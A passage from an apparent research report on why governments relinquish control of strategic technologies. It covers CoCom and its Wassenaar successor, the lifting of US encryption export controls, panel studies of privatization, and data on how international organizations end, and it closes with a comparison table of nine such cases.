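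These disputes do not easily explain why CoCom ended when it did, because the allies had them under every American president from Truman onward and still kept the committee. Trade with the Warsaw Pact was also never more than 10% of the members' total trade. The exporters got their way only when their governments stopped fearing the countries that wanted to buy the goods.

If the disputes had broken CoCom, cooperation among its members should have declined before it closed. Cupitt and Grillot (1997), in *COCOM Is Dead, Long Live COCOM*, tested the similar and widely held expectation that cooperation would decline once the Soviet threat had gone. They assessed six categories of cooperative behaviour in 1985–89 and 1990–94. Cooperation increased in most categories in the last years of the Cold War and in every category after 1989. They concluded that the members had come to see themselves as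 a community of liberal states, and that this explained the increase better than the conventional theories did.

The finding counts against the idea that CoCom collapsed in a quarrel, but the 1990–94 period ends in the year CoCom closed, so it cannot show how well the members cooperated without a veto. They may also have found cooperation easier because a shorter control list upset fewer exporters and left less to argue about.

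The disputes had more influence on the organization that followed CoCom. Paul Freedenberg, who had run export administration under Ronald Reagan, told Congress that because the allies resented American domination, the United States would have to accept a new organization without CoCom's discipline.

### Why the members built a successor

Governments could have let export cooperation lapse, or kept CoCom and given it a new purpose, as they did with NATO. Lipson asks why they did neither. Governments wanted some joint controls because the 1991 Gulf War had shown how far Iraq's weapons programmes had advanced, partly with imported technology. In mid-1993 the United States proposed a broader body concerned with arms build-ups anywhere. CoCom was unsuitable because former communist countries, some of them now candidates for membership, saw it as a relic of the Cold War.

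Lipson tests three theories of international relations against CoCom and its successor. Realists, who explain cooperation by power and common threats, can account for CoCom but not for its successor, whose members disagreed about the threat. Neoliberals, who see institutions as bargains between self-interested states, can explain why countries wanted to join, since membership promised better access to Western technology. But the Americans wanted the bargain to include monitoring to catch cheats, while the Europeans mainly wanted it to harmonize policies. Lipson therefore gives considerable weight to constructivism, the theory that shared norms and identities shape what states want. In his view, governments joined partly because controlling arms exports had become something a responsible state does.

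This is plausible for countries such as Bulgaria, which lobbied hard to join, though it also had a practical interest in Western technology. It is less plausible for Russia. The United States opposed Russian membership because Russia was selling submarines and tanks to Iran, while the Europeans refused to start without Russia. In June 1995 Russia promised to make no new arms contracts with Iran, and the Americans gave way. Twenty-eight states agreed to create the Wassenaar Arrangement that December, and 33, including Russia, settled its rules in July 1996.

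| | CoCom | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 17 allied states | 33 at its founding, including former targets |
| Target | The Soviet bloc and China | No named country |
| Sale of a listed item to a target or non-member | Every member had to consent | The exporting government decides |
| If one member refuses a sale | The sale is dead | Another may make it, but must report sales of sensitive items, usually within 60 days |
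| Lists | Atomic energy, munitions, industrial | Munitions and dual-use goods, with stricter tiers for sensitive items |

When Wassenaar replaced CoCom, pooled control in effect became national control based on shared, detailed lists. Members still require export licences at home, so a German or American firm cannot ship a listed machine tool wherever it likes. But a government that refuses a sale can no longer veto the same sale by a firm in another member state.

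Only half the members reported dual-use sales in the first, voluntary exchange of September 1996, though participation improved the following year. In December 1999 the United States proposed barring members from selling what another member had refused to sell. This would have restored part of the veto, but the Russian and Ukrainian delegates reportedly blocked it.

Western governments again see great-power threats, but they have found it difficult to recover a joint system of export controls. Russia still belongs to Wassenaar and has obstructed changes to the group's control lists. After the invasion of Ukraine, Wolf and Weinstein (2022) called for a new regime among a core group of democracies. The United States has relied on its own laws and on separate deals with a few allies to control AI chips.

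### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Keys are strings of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. Until the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, largely determined American encryption policy.

The fullest account of the controls is the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), which a committee of 16 experts wrote at the request of Congress. American law classed encryption as a munition, and until 1983 a firm needed a separate State Department licence for every export. The Commerce Department, which licensed dual-use goods, had to decide within 120 days, accept review by a judge and consider whether foreign firms sold an equivalent product. The State Department had none of these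 obligations, so it could refuse a licence even if the exporter showed that foreign firms sold the same thing.

The government gave way in steps.

| Year | What firms could newly export |
|---|---|
| 1983 | Products for many customers under a single licence |
| 1990 | Products that only check identity or detect tampering, under the milder Commerce rules |
| 1992 | Mass-market software with 40-bit keys, under the Commerce rules |
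| 1996 | Products with 56-bit keys, if the firm promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover keys |
| 1998 | 56-bit products without that promise, and stronger ones for certain industries in many countries |
| 2000 | Products with keys of any length, after one government review |

The 40-bit limit soon became hard to defend. In summer 1995 Damien Doligez, of the French research institute INRIA, found a 40-bit key in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also took eight days, using one $83,000 machine. The committee could find no analysis behind the figure of 40 and thought it was probably a political compromise. A 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long to find, but in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000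 that found one in under three days.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a way to spread strong encryption without losing the ability to listen in on calls. The NSA had designed a telephone chip called Clipper, which used 80-bit keys. Under an arrangement known as key escrow, the government would keep a copy of each chip's own key, split between two agencies. Investigators with legal authority to tap a call could obtain both halves and decode the call. The administration also promised to make Clipper products easy to export.

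Use of the chip was voluntary, and few people outside the government wanted it. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a telephone whose keys the American government held. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could keep the strong encryption while defeating the escrow. The administration then tried to extend escrow to software, offering easier exports in 1995 for products with 64-bit keys if an approved party held copies of the keys. The 1996 rule on 56-bit products was also meant to promote escrow. Escrow could work only if people lacked better alternatives, and by then software without it was easy to find.

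### How far encryption had spread

The main factual dispute was how much encryption was available abroad. Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by the end of March 1996, including American ones, and said the foreign products seemed about as good as the American ones. A study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, released in January 1996, found no foreign-made general-purpose software with built-in encryption. Both could be right, because the company also counted specialized security programs, which few people used.

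The committee examined brochures and manuals from the company's survey and found serious flaws. One British program accepted a key of a single character, and another recommended one master key for a whole organization. The surveyors had obtained fewer than a tenth of the about 800 products they had brochures for. American products were not necessarily better. A reviewer with no special training in cryptography took under two hours to open the "protected" files of four of eight popular American programs.

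The committee concluded that the controls had slowed the spread of encryption, because American firms made more than half of the world's sales of information technology and few foreign firms offered word processors or browsers with encryption built in. The controls had not kept encryption from major powers, which made their own. The committee also could not tell how much of the delay the controls had caused, since few Americans were using encryption either.

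The foreign supply of encryption products kept growing. The company had identified 450 foreign products when it briefed the committee in 1994 and 1995. A George Washington University survey in June 1999 found 805 from 35 countries, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. Software also spreads more easily than milling machines, because one copy taken abroad can be copied perfectly any number of times. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compared four technologies, including encryption, and found that governments have far more trouble controlling things without a physical form.

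The United States tried to slow foreign sales through the Wassenaar Arrangement. In December 1998 the arrangement's members agreed to control mass-market encryption products with keys longer than 64 bits. But each government still made its own licensing decisions, and the members dropped the limit two years later.

### Industry and the security agencies

American software firms had strong reasons to oppose the controls. They made about half their sales abroad, and selling a version with strong encryption at home and a weaker one elsewhere meant paying to market and support both. Many sold only the weak version. Netscape put the weak version of its browser on the Internet, where foreigners could download it, and most Americans used that version because it was easier to get. So the controls weakened security inside the United States, where the law did not limit encryption.

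The firms found allies in Congress. Tech Monitor reported that hearings on encryption would begin on 12 June 1996 before a subcommittee led by Senator Conrad Burns, the main co-sponsor of a bill to free its use. By 1999 more than half the members of the House had co-sponsored another such bill. The courts also threatened the controls. In May 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that restricting the export of encryption source code violated the right to free speech, though the full court later agreed to rehear the case.

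The firms pushed first and gained from the outcome, which is consistent with their having captured the policy. Carpenter and Moss also require evidence that policy moved away from the public interest, and that evidence is weak here. The committee, whose members included a former deputy director of the NSA, thought wider use of encryption would protect businesses, individuals and the government itself. It recommended gradually relaxing the export controls without abolishing them.

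According to the committee, senior intelligence officials accepted that interception would become harder in the long run, and the controls were meant to delay this. The security agencies' case for the controls had little to do with the Soviet Union. Louis Freeh, the director of the FBI, told Congress that encryption the police could not break would help terrorists and drug traffickers.

Clinton took this argument seriously. In November 1996 he moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list, but he exempted it from the rule that made officials consider foreign availability. He said that exports could harm national security even where comparable foreign products existed. The government next loosened the controls in September 1998, less than six weeks after al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing more than 200 people. That timing suggests that a fading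 threat was not the cause.

In September 1999 the administration announced that it would drop most of the remaining limits, and the new rules took effect in January 2000. Firms could sell encryption of any strength to private customers almost anywhere after a single review. Exports to Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria remained illegal, and some sales to other governments still needed a licence. The administration also asked Congress for $80 million for an FBI centre to help police deal with encrypted evidence. The committee had recommended a similar compromise in 1996. *NRC Recommendations Could Enhance Security* (Washington Technology, 1996) reported that the committee wanted weaker controls, more research money and penalties for using encryption in crimes.

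### Separating the two causes

CoCom is fairly strong evidence that a fading threat can lead governments to give up pooled control. Technology leaked for two decades while the members kept the committee and sometimes tightened its controls, but within two years of the Soviet Union's end they agreed to close it. If the Soviet Union had lasted until 1995, CoCom probably would have too, perhaps with a shorter list of controlled goods. The spread of technology explains why members removed particular goods from the list, such as personal computers. Members also had commercial motives, and their general turn towards free trade in the 1980s may have contributed.

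The encryption case gives stronger evidence that a fading threat did not end the controls than that diffusion did. The agencies were as worried in 1999 as in 1993, and the government gave up the controls anyway. But foreign products had not fully replaced American ones by then, and the government loosened the rules in so many steps that it is hard to identify a trigger. Diffusion made the controls less useful every year, but the software industry, Congress and the courts probably had more influence on when they ended.

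The growth of the Internet also gave the government a security reason to loosen the controls, which fits none of the six proposed causes. Officials had let banks use strong encryption long before other customers because they wanted to protect the financial system. As ordinary firms and shoppers began sending payment details online, they needed the same protection, and the controls themselves became a security problem.

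## What statistical studies of privatization show

Budget pressure and belief in private ownership both contributed to the Landsat and uranium sales, but two cases are too few to show which mattered more. Economists and political scientists have tried to measure such causes with panels, datasets that follow many countries over many years. Panels include years in which governments sold nothing, so they avoid the mistake Geddes described of studying only cases where the outcome occurred.

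### How a regression separates causes that rose together

The possible causes of privatization grew stronger together in the 1980s and 1990s, so worldwide totals cannot show which of them led governments to sell. Panel data, which track many countries over time, help because the changes reached countries at different times and to different degrees.

Suppose two countries had right-wing governments in 1990, but one had twice as much debt relative to the size of its economy. If the more indebted country privatized more, that is evidence that debt leads to privatization. If a third country replaced a left-wing government with a right-wing one while its debt stayed level, and privatization then increased, that is evidence that the governing party matters. A regression combines such comparisons to estimate how much privatization changes with one factor when the other measured factors stay the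 same.

Countries also differ in lasting ways that are hard to measure, such as how much their citizens trust private business. Researchers can account for this with country fixed effects, which compare each country only with its own average. They can also add a term for each year, which removes the effect of anything that happened everywhere at once, such as a worldwide fashion for privatization. The two most detailed studies described below report no year terms, so some of the worldwide wave may appear in their results as an effect of debt or of anything else that was rising at the time.

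### Debt and the decision to sell

*Privatisation Around the World* (Bortolotti, Fantini and Siniscalco, 2001), a draft of an article published in 2004, covers 34 rich and poor countries from 1977 to 1999. It leaves out the former communist countries, where a private sector barely existed before privatization. Governments made at least one sizeable sale in 251 of the 589 country-years (one country in one year) in the data.

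The economists asked first whether a government sold anything in a given year, and then how much it raised. For the first question they used a probit model, a regression that keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 100%. Because sales can reduce debt, they used the previous year's debt to predict each year's sales, though they acknowledged that this only partly solved the problem.

The average chance of a sale in any one year was 43%. In the version of the model that gives each country its own baseline, a right-wing government raises that chance to about 55%, and additional public debt equal to 20% of GDP raises it to about 47%. The estimate for right-wing governments is imprecise, and the data are compatible with anything from 40% to 68%.

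Debt had a much stronger effect in the OECD countries alone than in the full sample. For an OECD country with a 50% chance of a sale, an extra ten percentage points of debt relative to GDP raised the chance to about 71%, and a right-wing government raised it to about 70%. In the full sample, debt would have had to rise by nearly fifty points to match the effect of a right-wing government.

Debt seems to have pushed governments into selling something, but it had no clear effect on how much money they raised in the years when they did sell. Party seems to have had more influence on the amount. In the OECD, right-wing governments raised more than others by about 0.4% of GDP a year, or $4 billion in an economy of $1 trillion.

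Domestic stock markets were also larger in the country-years with a sale, worth 50% of GDP on average against 27% in the others. A government can sell a large company to the public only if investors can absorb the shares, and it gets a better price when they are eager to buy. Megginson, Netter and Chahyadi (2005), in *Size and Impact of Privatisation*, put worldwide proceeds at $40 billion in 1988, $180 billion at the peak in 2000, and less than $50 billion in 2003, after share prices had crashed. Debt and party beliefs changed far less over those three years. A healthy stock market is best seen as an enabling condition, and a slump can delay a sale that a government has already decided to make.

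### Party and the amount sold

The money raised by privatization is a flawed measure of how much a government has given up. It ignores nationalization, and a government with little to sell will raise little even if it is keen to privatize. Obinger, Schmitt and Zohlnhöfer (2014), in *Partisan Politics and Privatization in OECD Countries*, instead measured how much of the economy remained state-owned, using data they collected on 1,544 current and former public enterprises in 20 OECD countries from 1980 to 2007.

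Their index adds up the turnover of a country's public enterprises and divides it by GDP. A firm counts in full if it is a department of a ministry, at 75% if it is a separate public corporation, and at 50% if it is an ordinary company that the state owns outright. Selling half the shares in such a company lowers its weight to 25%. Across the 20 countries, the average fell from 5.5% of GDP in 1980 to about 2.7% in 2007, and in Britain it fell from 7.1% to 0.3%.

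The political scientists then calculated how much the index fell under each of the 108 cabinets that lasted at least a year. The average fall was 0.37 points of GDP. Other things being equal, the index fell about 0.8 points less under a cabinet made up entirely of social democrats and communists than under one with no left-wing ministers. Under average conditions, a cabinet without left-wing ministers would cut the state's holdings by nearly 0.7 points, and an all-left cabinet would increase them by about 0.1. The true gap could be anywhere from close to zero to 1.5 points. Cabinets led by Christian democrats were no more or less likely to privatize than the rest.

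The effect of debt was much smaller. A country with 29 points of GDP more debt than another, a typical difference in the sample, reduced its state holdings by about 0.15 points more per cabinet. With country fixed effects, the estimate for debt stayed about the same size but became too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The party effect shrank by about two-fifths but remained clear.

A deadline seems to have mattered more than the level of debt. The Maastricht Treaty set limits on debt and deficits for countries that wanted to join the euro, with 1997 as the test year. Cabinets of European Union countries that served between 1993 and 1997 reduced state holdings by about 0.4 points more than other cabinets did. Sale proceeds did not count towards the deficit target, but they reduced debt and therefore future interest payments. Italy, whose debt stood at 105% of GDP in 1992, raised about $100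 billion from sales over the next eight years. Similarly, the political contest over the budget explained the date of the American uranium sale better than any shortage of money did. But the European Union was also opening telephone and energy markets in the mid-1990s, and the Maastricht estimate may partly reflect that.

### Where the studies disagree about ideology

Six years earlier, two of the same researchers had reached a different conclusion about party. *Partisan politics, globalization, and the determinants of privatization proceeds in advanced democracies* (Zohlnhöfer, Obinger and Wolf, 2008) compared what EU and OECD countries raised from privatization between 1990 and 2000. It found that the governing party affected proceeds only where economic problems were moderate. Governments with severe problems, especially with their budgets, privatized regardless of their politics. An earlier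 version (Obinger and Zohlnhöfer, 2005) also found that militant unions and a wider dispersal of political power reduced proceeds.

| Study | Countries and years | Outcome | Effect of party | Effect of debt and budget pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bortolotti and colleagues (draft) | 34 countries, 1977–99 | Whether a government sold anything, and how much it raised | Right-wing governments were more likely to sell, and raised more in the OECD | Made a sale more likely, with no clear effect on proceeds |
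| Zohlnhöfer and colleagues | EU and OECD, 1990–2000 | Money raised | Only where economic problems were moderate | Strong |
| Obinger and colleagues | 20 OECD countries, 1980–2007 | Fall in state holdings under each cabinet | Left-wing cabinets gave up less | Small for debt, larger for the Maastricht deadline |

The 2014 study contradicts the 2008 one most directly on the years before the euro. Obinger and colleagues found that party differences in the EU grew between 1993 and 1997, when they should have vanished if budget pressure forces all parties to act alike. They suggest that left-wing governments were willing to meet the targets by raising taxes, while right-wing governments preferred to sell companies. This is plausible, but they offered it after seeing an unexpected result, and only about 28 cabinets in their data served in the EU in those years. They also found that party made almost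 no difference in EU countries over the whole period, which is hard to reconcile with a wider gap just before the euro.

The studies may disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. A left-wing government that sold shares in its telephone company while its other state firms grew would score high on money raised and low on the index. The index can also change without any decision about ownership. Norway's rose from 5.3% of GDP to 12.5%, mainly because its oil companies increased their sales, so Obinger and colleagues left Norway out of their main regressions.

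The wider literature is just as divided. Obinger and colleagues report in their review that Carles Boix found a clear party effect in 19 OECD democracies between 1979 and 1992, that a study of three infrastructure industries found one in the 1980s but not in the 1990s, and that several other studies found none. They list the published version of *Privatisation around the world* (Bortolotti, Fantini and Siniscalco 2004) among the studies that found no party effect on money raised in the OECD. The draft had reported such an effect, so the result probably depended on details of the method.

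Deciding which party was responsible for a sale is also difficult. In France, a left-wing government replaced a right-wing one in June 1997, and each completed two sales that year. Bortolotti and colleagues classed the whole year as left-wing because the new government had raised 93% of the money. But a large sale takes months to prepare, so a new government may be completing one that its opponents started.

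Party beliefs probably had a substantial effect on privatization in the 1980s, when left-wing parties still defended public ownership. Their effect in the 1990s is less certain, because by then many left-wing governments were privatizing too. This could be because privatization had become a fashion that crossed party lines, or because budget pressure had become strong enough to override party beliefs.

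### Lenders and imitation

Governments can copy one another's reforms, and a model that includes only each country's own debts and parties cannot detect this. In *The Worldwide Diffusion of Market-Oriented Infrastructure Reform, 1977–1999*, Henisz, Zelner and Guillén (2005) looked for such copying in the telephone and electricity industries of up to 71 countries and territories. They examined when each country sold its state-owned firms, set up a regulator formally separate from the government, ended political interference in regulation in practice, and let more than one company serve customers. They modeled the four reforms together because a country that adopts one may be more likely to adopt the others.

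They distinguished three pressures from abroad:

- **Coercion** comes from lenders such as the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble.
- **Normative emulation** means copying what countries with close ties, such as trading partners, have come to treat as proper policy.
- **Competitive mimicry** means copying rivals, for example countries that sell similar goods to the same customers, for fear of losing business to them.

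All three had an effect, so imitation seems to have been a separate cause. The evidence is not conclusive, because countries that trade with each other often face the same pressures at the same time. If two neighbours sold their telephone companies in 1996, the later seller may have copied the earlier one, or both may have been reacting to cheaper equipment and the same treaty deadline.

The effect of loans differed from one reform to another, so Henisz and colleagues warned that lenders could lead a country to adopt some of the reforms without the rest. For example, a government that sells its telephone monopoly before it has an independent regulator may replace a public monopoly with a private one. An earlier version of the research, *International Coercion, Emulation and Policy Diffusion*, covered up to 205 countries and territories and found that the lenders' influence grew over time.

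Reforms made under pressure may also be less secure. Henisz and Zelner (2005), in *Resistance to multilateral influence on reform*, studied the political backlash against private infrastructure projects that international lenders had encouraged. They predicted much more resistance in countries without established checks and balances, and where the investors were inexperienced. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, the researchers examined three decades of reforms and found a link between troubled projects and the presence of the IMF or the World Bank. Lenders tend to work in countries already in difficulty, though, so some of these projects might have failed anyway.

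### How far the results apply to strategic technologies

Most of the sales behind these estimates were of telephone companies, banks and utilities, and few of the other companies sold ran a technology that governments regarded as strategic. Neither the 34-country sample nor the 20-country sample includes the United States, so both omit the uranium and Landsat sales. The outcomes are also totals for a whole country, so a government that sold its telephone company to pay its debts but refused to sell its enrichment plants would count as a keen privatizer.

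The data published in 2014 end in 2007, just before governments rescued and partly nationalized many banks, so the studies provide little evidence about what makes governments take companies back. They also don't measure the loosening of restrictions such as export controls. Most of the sales they count were partial. Between 1977 and 1999, governments sold a majority of the shares in only 30% of the 617 companies they offered to the public.

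None of the sales involved a pooled arrangement such as Intelsat. The regressions treat each government as deciding for itself, but in a joint body an election in one member country changes only that country's vote.

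## What the records of ended international organizations show

Statistical evidence on pooled control comes instead from political scientists who have compiled lists of the organizations governments have set up together since 1815, with end dates for those that ended. Because the lists also include organizations that lasted, researchers can check whether the ones that ended were different.

### How researchers decide that an organization has ended

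The standard list, the Correlates of War dataset, includes any organization with at least three member states, regular meetings and a permanent secretariat. An organization counts as ended if it shows no activity for ten years, or if another organization replaces or absorbs it. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) enlarged the list to 561 organizations founded between 1815 and 2005 and found that 218 of them had ended by 2015.

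Of the organizations that ended, 61 were replaced by successors and 40 merged with existing bodies. Members dissolved 58 without a formal successor, 48 lapsed through inactivity, and four ended when their treaties expired. She could not establish how the few others ended.

The ten-year rule sometimes gives the wrong result. The Arab Maghreb Union stopped holding meetings in 1994 and would have counted as dead by 2004, but it resumed activities in 2012.

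Of the 561 international organizations on one list, 218 had ended, although scholars had long assumed that such organizations rarely do. Those 218 lasted 23 years on average, and 47 of them lasted less than ten. The list includes no organization founded after 2005, so all 561 had at least ten years in which they could have ended. About one in twelve therefore ended within a decade of its founding, and at least one in five within two decades.

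### Upheaval, age and size

A later paper, *What kills international organisations?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2020), counts 216 ended organizations and examines why they ended. Endings were most common during the two World Wars, the Great Depression and the years after the Cold War. In such upheavals, 18 to 35% of existing organizations ended per decade, compared with 0 to 19% in calmer periods.

She also used hazard analysis, which compares how quickly different kinds of organization end, counting at each moment only those that still exist. A hazard ratio of 3 for security bodies, for example, would mean they end at three times the rate of the comparison group.

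Organizations with more members lasted longer. The 2018 paper's estimates imply that each extra member lowers the risk of ending by about 3%. But the paper uses 2015 membership for surviving organizations, so part of this relationship probably exists because successful organizations attract members. Comparing membership before a crisis avoids this problem. Of the 47 organizations that existed in 1914, the 16 that the First World War ended had seven members on average, and the survivors had 14. The difference was much smaller in the Second World War, when the organizations that ended averaged 20 members and the survivors 23.

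The evidence on whether young organizations are more likely to end is less consistent. Across the two centuries, the risk of ending falls over an organization's first decades and levels off at about fifty years. Between 1939 and 1949, 55% of organizations less than ten years old ended, about twice the overall rate. But after 1989, 10% of organizations that young ended, compared with 18% of all organizations.

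Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also lists a lack of centralized structures as a risk, but this is the weakest of her claims about which organizations are vulnerable. She scored each organization from 0 to 3 on whether it could settle disputes, monitor members and enforce rules. The organizations that ended between 1939 and 1949 were more centralized than the survivors, and she found that centralization gave no significant protection in either of the two periods she compared closely.

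### The size of the staff

Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, reached a different conclusion from a sample of 150 organizations. They counted an organization as dead only if nothing replaced or absorbed it, which left 36 deaths. Wars between members, falling incomes, changes in the balance of power and the number of rival organizations had no significant effect. The main predictor was staff size. Organizations with more than fifty employees had between a tenth and a quarter of the risk of death that smaller ones had.

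Only four large organizations in the sample died outright, including the League of Nations, the commission that supervised the occupied Rhineland after the First World War, and Comecon, the Soviet bloc's economic organization. Debre and Dijkstra link these deaths to German rearmament, the Second World War and the end of the Cold War. They conclude that such shocks mainly endanger small organizations, which partly reconciles their results with Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's.

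Their estimate is probably too high. They had exact staff numbers for only 100 of the 150 organizations, and most of the missing numbers were for organizations that had failed. If they found no sign of a large staff in the literature, they coded the organization as small, so an obscure one that failed was likely to count as small whatever its true size. They also deliberately included prominent survivors such as the UN and NATO. Still, the result fits what is known about how secretariats behave. When the United States stopped paying UNESCO in 2011, for example, the organization's own officials led the response to the budget crisis.

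### Technical organizations

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counts an organization as technical if it mainly does scientific work, sets standards or provides practical services such as coordinating the post. The table gives the shares of technical and other organizations that ended in each of six periods.

| Period | Organizations that ended | Share of non-technical bodies | Share of technical bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
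| 1914–23, First World War and aftermath | 16 | 46% | 11% |
| 1929–38, Great Depression | 15 | 24% | 29% |
| 1939–49, Second World War and aftermath | 19 | 38% | 16% |
| 1956–67, decolonization | 22 | 19% | 19% |
| 1968–78, relative calm | 16 | 12% | 6% |
| 1989–97, end of the Cold War | 48 | 18% | 9% |

Technical organizations usually survived wars better than others. One likely reason is that leaving is difficult once national systems depend on shared rules. Members also have less to fight over when the rules do not make any of them much stronger than the others. The International Telecommunication Union, founded in 1865 to connect national telegraph systems, has outlived several later telecommunications bodies and taken over their work.

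Eilstrup-Sangiovanni suggests that technical organizations face a different danger, which is that technological change in their own field can make their services obsolete. Her figures include no measure of technological change, so they can't test this idea. The technical bodies fared worst in an economic depression, and she offers a shortage of funds as a plausible explanation. Even that result is uncertain, because it rests on 15 endings and because the published rate for all organizations in the period, 22%, is lower than the rate for either group, which can't be right if the two groups make up the whole.

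The Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, which promoted the use of computers, is the best example of technological change ending an organization. It is the fourth large organization that died in Debre and Dijkstra's sample, and the only one to do so without a geopolitical shock. They attribute its end to a rapidly changing field and competition from UNESCO. However, it had no power to restrict computers, so its members gave up a forum rather than control over the technology.

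A technical mandate protects an organization only while its members see the work as neutral. In the 1950s and 1960s, technical bodies that joined colonial powers with their former colonies ended as often as political ones, perhaps because the new states saw them as tools of foreign influence. Railways offer a closer parallel to a strategic technology. A European conference founded in 1882 set common standards for rolling stock, but armies also moved by rail. France and Germany competed to dominate the conference, which deadlocked after 1914 and dissolved in 1938.

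Security organizations are more than twice as likely to end as technical ones. The 2018 estimates put the ratio at nearly four to one if an organization with a successor counts as having survived, because members usually replace technical bodies but abandon security bodies. Committees such as CoCom dealt with technical goods, but members created them to weaken an enemy, so the rate for security organizations is probably the better guide to their prospects.

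### Withdrawals and lost income

A treaty body with three members stops counting as an intergovernmental organization if one leaves, while a body with 150 can lose several. But the effect of a withdrawal also depends on what the departing member takes with it. In November 1936 Germany renounced the international commissions that governed navigation on its rivers. The Elbe and Oder commissions never met again, but the Rhine commission still exists, largely because the Western Allies controlled the river after the Second World War.

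Withdrawals have also ended organizations whose members had alternatives. In 1970 members dissolved a locust-control service in southern Africa after newly independent states had left to form their own group. The Western European Union, a defence organization, began to decline when the European Union took over its main tasks. Britain later announced that it would leave, and the remaining members closed the organization in 2011. Both cases fit Lipscy's argument that alternatives give members leverage.

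UNESCO and the UN agency for Palestinian refugees have both survived the loss of American funding. The refugee agency lobbied other governments for larger contributions when the United States stopped funding it in 2018. An organization seems able to continue despite departures and unpaid dues if enough of the remaining members still want what it does. A body that controls a technology would be most at risk if a member with its own factories and engineers left, because that member could take much of the technology with it.

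The effect of economic crises is harder to measure. Debre and Dijkstra found that falling national income among members had no significant effect, but income is only a rough guide to whether governments pay their contributions. During the Depression and the Second World War, some organizations stopped work because they had no funds and their representatives could not meet.

Organizations with their own income coped better. Seven countries founded the Bank for International Settlements in 1930, chiefly to handle German war reparations, and it lost that task two years later. In 1944 the conference that created the International Monetary Fund called for the bank's liquidation. The bank survived because it could cover its own costs and because European central bankers lobbied to keep it. Intelsat's income kept it solvent but also made it worth buying.

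### What passes to a successor

Cooperation sometimes continues after an organization ends. In *Governance abhors a vacuum*, Dijkstra, Debre and Heinkelmann-Wild (2023) traced what happened to 26 major organizations that had ended. They defined major organizations as those with a large share of the world's states as members, strong institutions or at least fifty staff.

Each organization received a score from 0 to 3 on two scales. On the legal and institutional scale, it got one point if another body took over its functions, another if that body kept its institutional structure, and a third if the two had a formal legal link. On the asset scale, it got one point if another body inherited some of its property, another if that body took on a substantial part of its staff, and a third if that body received all its assets automatically.

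Other institutions fully replaced nine of the 26 organizations and took over some of the functions or assets of another twelve. Members completely dismantled only five: the Warsaw Pact and Comecon, which ended as the Soviet Union weakened; two smaller bodies that relied heavily on one dominant member; and the Rhineland commission, which had a fixed expiry date.

Several organizations that pooled advanced technology have some of the highest scores. In 1975 the members of two European bodies, one for building rockets and one for space research, merged them into the European Space Agency, which had broadly the same member governments and a larger task. An organization that pools control of a technology can therefore formally end because its members want more pooled control.

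Intelsat also scores high on continuity, because a successor with a formal legal link to it took over its satellites and services. It falls short of the maximum because privatization required a different institutional structure. On the question of control, that missing point matters more than all the others, because the governments no longer owned the satellites, even though the satellites kept working.

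The scales suit the question Dijkstra and colleagues asked, whether international work continues after an organization ends, but they treat transfer to a private company much like transfer to another intergovernmental body. CoCom would probably also earn points for continuity because most of its functions passed to the Wassenaar Arrangement, even though its members lost their veto over each other's exports. So the 21 organizations with some continuity should not all be counted as cases in which governments kept control.

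Classifying how international organizations ended involves judgement. Existing datasets give conflicting classifications for about a fifth of the endings. For example, one codes the League of Nations as replaced by the United Nations, and another codes it as dead.

### Applying the averages to control of a technology

The records are most useful as a base rate. At least a fifth of international organizations have ended within twenty years, so a treaty alone may not keep a new one going. Wide membership, independent income and a large staff seem to help, although the evidence on staff size is weaker than it looks.

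However, an organization's survival is a poor measure of whether governments kept control. The European space bodies count as ended, although their members went on to cooperate more closely. Intelsat counts as surviving until 2001, although it lost its legal protection from American rivals in the 1980s. A committee that met every year while removing everything from its control list would also count as surviving. Datasets of this kind record dissolutions well, but they miss most cases in which governments allowed competition or loosened rules, which is often how they give up control.

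The features that keep an organization alive may not keep it under public control. Debre and Dijkstra expect large staffs to resist closure because officials want to preserve their organization. Intelsat's managers wanted to preserve theirs, and they concluded that the way to do so was to leave the treaty and become a company. An organization with valuable assets, its own revenue and capable managers is well placed to survive a crisis, but it is also easy to sell.

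## Which causes recur when the cases are compared

Datasets of organizations miss most openings and loosenings, so case histories are better for comparing causes. The table covers nine unwindings. Intelsat has two rows because the American opening of 1984 and the privatization of 2001 had different causes.

"Contrary" means that conditions at the time were the opposite, as when a threat was growing. A question mark means that the evidence could support a different mark. The privatization column also includes the older belief in private enterprise and the belief in competition that influenced the US government in 1984.

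| Unwinding | Fading threat | Diffusion | Shortage of money | Fashion for privatization | Outside competitor | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First World War takeovers, 1919–20 | Trigger | Absent | Enabling | Enabling | Absent | Absent |
| Atomic monopoly, 1954 | Contrary | Enabling | Absent | Trigger? | Enabling | Absent |
| Intelsat opened to rivals, 1984 | Contrary | Enabling | Absent | Trigger | Absent? | Contrary |
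| Landsat, 1985 | Contrary | Absent | Enabling | Trigger | Absent | Absent |
| CoCom, 1994 | Trigger | Enabling | Absent | Enabling? | Absent | Absent |
| Uranium enrichment, 1998 | Enabling? | Enabling | Trigger? | Enabling | Enabling | Enabling |
| Inmarsat, 1999 | Absent | Enabling | Absent | Enabling | Trigger | Absent |
| Encryption, 2000 | Contrary | Enabling | Absent | Absent | Enabling | Absent? |
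| Intelsat privatized, 2001 | Absent | Enabling | Absent | Enabling | Trigger | Absent |

### The uranium row, cell by cell

Every one of the six causes played some part in the uranium sale, which makes its row the easiest to dispute.

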